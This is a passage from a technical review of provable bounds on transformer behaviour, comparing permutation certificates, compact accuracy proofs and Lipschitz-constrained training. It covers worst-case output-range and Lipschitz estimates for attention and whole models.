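The formula would give a flat bound if at least one head could still put nearly all of its attention on the free tokens in longer texts, since their share can't exceed 1. Dilution of attention doesn't explain the flat bound. If every token received equal attention, the share of 26 free tokens would fall from 33% in a text of 80 tokens to 14% in a text of 180, and the bound would fall too.

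The plots show upper bounds on W, so the sharp drops could partly reflect the method of proof. But the peak-to-peak difference, measured by running the model, was also flat below about 180 tokens, so the model's behaviour probably changes around that length. AG News articles are short, so the model may have had little training on longer texts, but the experiments don't test this explanation.

The algorithm certified the Hamlet passage after the repeated phrase at some lengths. It must also have certified some settings with random strings, news sentences and the Hemingway passage, because a further test started from certified strings of these kinds.

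In that test, the model went on generating text. Stambler and colleagues added each new token to the fixed part and ran the algorithm again. An unbroken run of certificates proves that the whole continuation is the same for every ordering of the free tokens. With the Hamlet passage after a repeated or random string, the bound stayed mostly constant and the certificates continued. With the Hemingway passage or with news sentences, the bound peaked after a few tokens and the certificates stopped. A failed test is inconclusive, so the continuation may still have been the same for every ordering after that.

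These experiments tested only the permutation algorithm on one small model, so they give no evidence about how well the general algorithm works in practice. Running the model on a few thousand orderings would have given lower bounds on W, which would have shown how loose the plotted bounds could be at most, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of trained transformers, rather than proving that an output never changes.

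Gross and colleagues trained 151 models, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and no feed-forward block or normalization. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The models all work in much the same way. They give more attention to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much as the next one down, and they copy the number they attend to.

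Each model has only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove its exact accuracy by trying them all. Knowing how the model works allows much shorter proofs, but these certify a lower accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Method of proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
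| Bound the parts of the model separately | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, without correcting for shared variables | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The second method works because an attention head returns a weighted average. If the model is right whenever the smaller numbers in an input are all equal, whatever their value, it's also right when they differ. So the proof only has to check combinations of the largest number, the query token and one other number. This takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and certifies almost the same accuracy.

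Bounding the parts separately takes even less computation but, like lifting, it lets a variable shared by two parts take a different value in each. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the variable's average effect from one part to the other before bounding them. In the table, this correction doubles the certified accuracy and adds almost no computation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering four objects. Its explanation of how these networks work gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test of such explanations, because a more accurate explanation should allow a tighter bound and a simpler one should allow a shorter proof.

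### Both kinds of bound on one matrix

Gross and colleagues also bounded a single quantity in several ways for one trained model. They don't describe the results in terms of W and Lip, but their numbers allow a direct comparison of the two.

Before scaling, the part of the attention score that depends only on the two tokens is an entry of a 64 × 64 matrix. Each row stands for a query token and each column for a token it can attend to. Multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector picks out a column, so the largest difference between two entries in the same row is W, in the infinity-norm, for this linear map over one-hot inputs.

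The matrix is a product of four others: two embedding matrices, a query matrix and a key matrix. Gross and colleagues separated it into a simple part, which gives larger numbers higher scores, and a remainder that looks like noise. To prove that the noise doesn't make the model's answers wrong, they needed a bound on W for the remainder. The true value of W is 1.85, but computing it requires multiplying all four matrices, which they wanted to avoid to keep the proof short.

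If the remainder is a product AB, then

W ≤ maxᵣ Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · (largest difference within row k of B).

This is the box formula for linear layers. The outputs of B on one-hot inputs lie in a box whose sides are the row differences, and A then acts on that box.

The other approach uses the Lipschitz constant. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart in the 2-norm, so W is at most √2 times the largest singular value. If finding that value takes too much computation, one can instead use the product of the four factors' largest singular values or the product of their Frobenius norms. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

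| Method | Bound on W | Multiple of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices | 1.85 (exact) | 1 |
| Row differences, after removing the two leading components of each factor | 5.67 | 3 |
| Row differences | 7.94 | 4 |
| √2 × Lipschitz constant of the product | 10.7 | 6 |
| √2 × product of the four Lipschitz constants | 43 | 23 |
| Row differences, one factor at a time | 97 | 52 |
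| √2 × product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 1,477 |

On average, the unscaled score rises by about 7 from one number to the next. The true noise is about a quarter of that increase, a bound of 7.94 is slightly more than the increase, and a bound of 43 is about six times the increase. A proof that uses 43 therefore can't rule out that the model attends more to 57 than to 63.

The row-difference method isn't always better. Applied one factor at a time, it gives a bound of 97, more than twice the bound from the four Lipschitz constants. This version replaces every entry of the earlier matrices with its absolute value, so positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. The effect can be large. For example, a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s has absolute row sums of 32, but its largest singular value is only about 11. This version is very fast, though, with a running time proportional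 to the number of parameters. Computing the Frobenius norms takes about as long and gives a bound 28 times as large.

The choice also affects how much accuracy the final proof certifies. When Gross and colleagues simplified the attention scores in this way, certified accuracy averaged 67.5% using row differences and 28.4% using singular values alone, with about the same amount of computation.

The same matrices show how quickly products of Lipschitz constants become loose bounds. The four factors have constants of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, but the true constant of their product is 7.6. The bound is already about four times too large, with no nonlinear layers involved.

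### Steepness on real data

Luo and colleagues prove the rule behind these products, Lip(g∘f) ≤ Lip(g)·Lip(f). For two linear layers, the two sides are equal only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the second layer stretches most, and trained layers rarely align this well.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Khromov and Singh later compared simple upper and lower bounds on the constant for a range of networks. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites the NP-hardness result as the reason people who want to control a transformer's constant usually change its architecture.

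Nair measured softmax in language models and found that the bound for a single layer can be almost exact. But for an image classifier's class scores, the ratios of output change to input change stayed well below the limit of 0.5.

Attention, too, is much less steep than this limit at many inputs. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, measured softmax in ViT-L, a large vision transformer that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. They proved that if x₁ and x₂ are the two largest attention weights for a token, the slope of softmax at that point is at most

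x₁(1 − x₁ + x₂).

If 196 tokens share the attention equally, the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian is 1/196, or about 0.005, about a hundredth of the worst case of 0.5. If one token has a weight of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the norm is about 0.02.

On ImageNet photographs, this formula exceeded the true slope by 3.5% on average over all heads and layers. The bound 2x₁(1 − x₁), which comes from the row sums in Nair's proof, exceeded it by 85%. An older bound, the largest weight, was about 21 times the true slope on average.

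Yudin and colleagues then bounded the slope of a whole attention head at a given input by

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖s),

where X holds the token vectors, P the attention weights, and s is the largest softmax slope for any token. V and A are the value matrix and the matrix that determines the scores, as before. On 5,000 images, this bound was considerably lower than earlier ones, including that of Castin and colleagues, which doesn't use the attention weights.

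Each of these values applies at one image. Certifying a region of images would require a bound on s that holds throughout the region.

Slopes at real images still matter for small disturbances. Yudin and colleagues trained another vision transformer with a penalty that keeps s small. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, its accuracy under a strong attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. They didn't measure W, so these results don't show how the penalty affects it.

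*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) also estimates Lipschitz constants by sampling. It uses 1,000 pairs of data points and 100 sets of weights at each of ten distances from the original model. The estimates rise gradually with distance. The paper calls the largest estimate an upper bound, but like any sampled value it is a lower bound on the true constant.

### Transformers trained to have a small Lipschitz constant

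Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the norms of a model's weight matrices after every training step. This let them calculate a Lipschitz bound in advance instead of measuring the finished model.

This required removing the layer normalization before each block, the normalization of queries and keys, and a tanh function that usually caps the logits. It also required replacing the activation function with a GELU rescaled to a maximum slope of 1, and dividing attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is the length of a query or key.

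To stop residual connections from multiplying the Lipschitz constant at every layer, Newhouse and colleagues replaced the sum x + G(x) with a weighted average:

(1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·G(x),

where N is the number of layers. If G has a constant of 1, so does the average, and depth no longer matters.

A model with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare under these limits, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the validation tokens correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published model, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the larger model may not have been carefully tuned.

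The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. The table shows how the Lipschitz bound changes with the largest norm allowed for a weight matrix. This norm is based on the root mean square of a vector's entries. The last column gives the largest absolute activation observed.

| Largest weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
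|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| No limit (standard architecture) | Infinite | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a limit of 16 matched the standard one but needed four times as much training text. Its Lipschitz bound has no practical use, because it guarantees an output change of less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is far too small for a 32-bit number to represent. Training the modified architecture without weight limits failed.

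Across 393,000 tokens of text, no activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160. Newhouse and colleagues think their bounds may be very loose because the activations were so small. The maximum activation is evidence about the range of values in the network rather than their rate of change, so it is closer to an estimate of W than of Lip. Newhouse and colleagues didn't report the largest slope on real text, and the true constant could be anywhere below 10²⁶⁴.

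*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* studies a related transformer design theoretically. For any fixed context, the transformer's output has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the query token. The paper proves that such transformers can approximate any function with this property on a bounded, closed domain. The proof doesn't show whether a good language model can have a constant that small. The bound also wouldn't by itself certify overwhelming, because the free tokens belong to the context, and the constant with respect to the context is finite but can be greater than 1.

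### What the two bounds would certify about the same transformer

None of these papers reports both W and a Lipschitz bound for a complete transformer, but the weight limits that Newhouse and colleagues used allow a rough comparison.

In the model with a Lipschitz bound of 10, no vector inside the network has a root mean square above 1, so any two final vectors are at most 2 apart. The output matrix has a norm of at most 1, and the model multiplies its logits by 8, so the logits for any two texts are at most 16 apart. The embeddings of any two texts are also at most 2 apart, so the Lipschitz bound limits the difference in logits to 10 × 2 = 20.

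The two bounds are close, but both are far too weak to prove that the next token will not change. They limit the root mean square change over the whole vocabulary, and a single logit can change by much more than that. With 50,000 logits, a root mean square change of 16 allows one logit to change by up to about 3,600.

For the model with weight norms of up to 16, the rule that Newhouse and colleagues use to bound activations implies that each block can multiply their size by at most 16 × 16 = 256. If the model has 12 layers with two blocks each, like the smallest version of GPT-2, the final vectors have a root mean square of at most 256²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. With the output matrix included, W is at most about 10⁶⁰. This bound is also useless, but it is about 200 powers of ten smaller than the Lipschitz bound, which grows faster because the constant for attention depends on the size of the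 activations as well as on the weights.

Layer normalization would make the bound on W much tighter. As shown earlier, normalizing the final vectors keeps them less than 2√d apart at any depth, where d is now the length of a token vector. Newhouse and colleagues removed normalization to obtain a Lipschitz bound, which also removed this limit on W. Someone designing a transformer for certification would have to decide which measure the certificate should use before choosing the architecture.

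Stambler and colleagues report bounds on W for the one-layer model in the overwhelming experiments, but no Lipschitz figure to compare them with. They warn that Lipschitz bounds are too loose for deeper models, which is consistent with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ above. They list multi-layer transformers as an important problem for further work and say that tighter bounds will need new ideas.

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem inside a single layer, where small errors in four matrices combined into a large worst-case error. They suspect that there's often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice, and therefore no short proof that they do. As one alternative, they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour. These estimates might scale to larger models, but they wouldn't protect against someone who chooses the free tokens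 deliberately.
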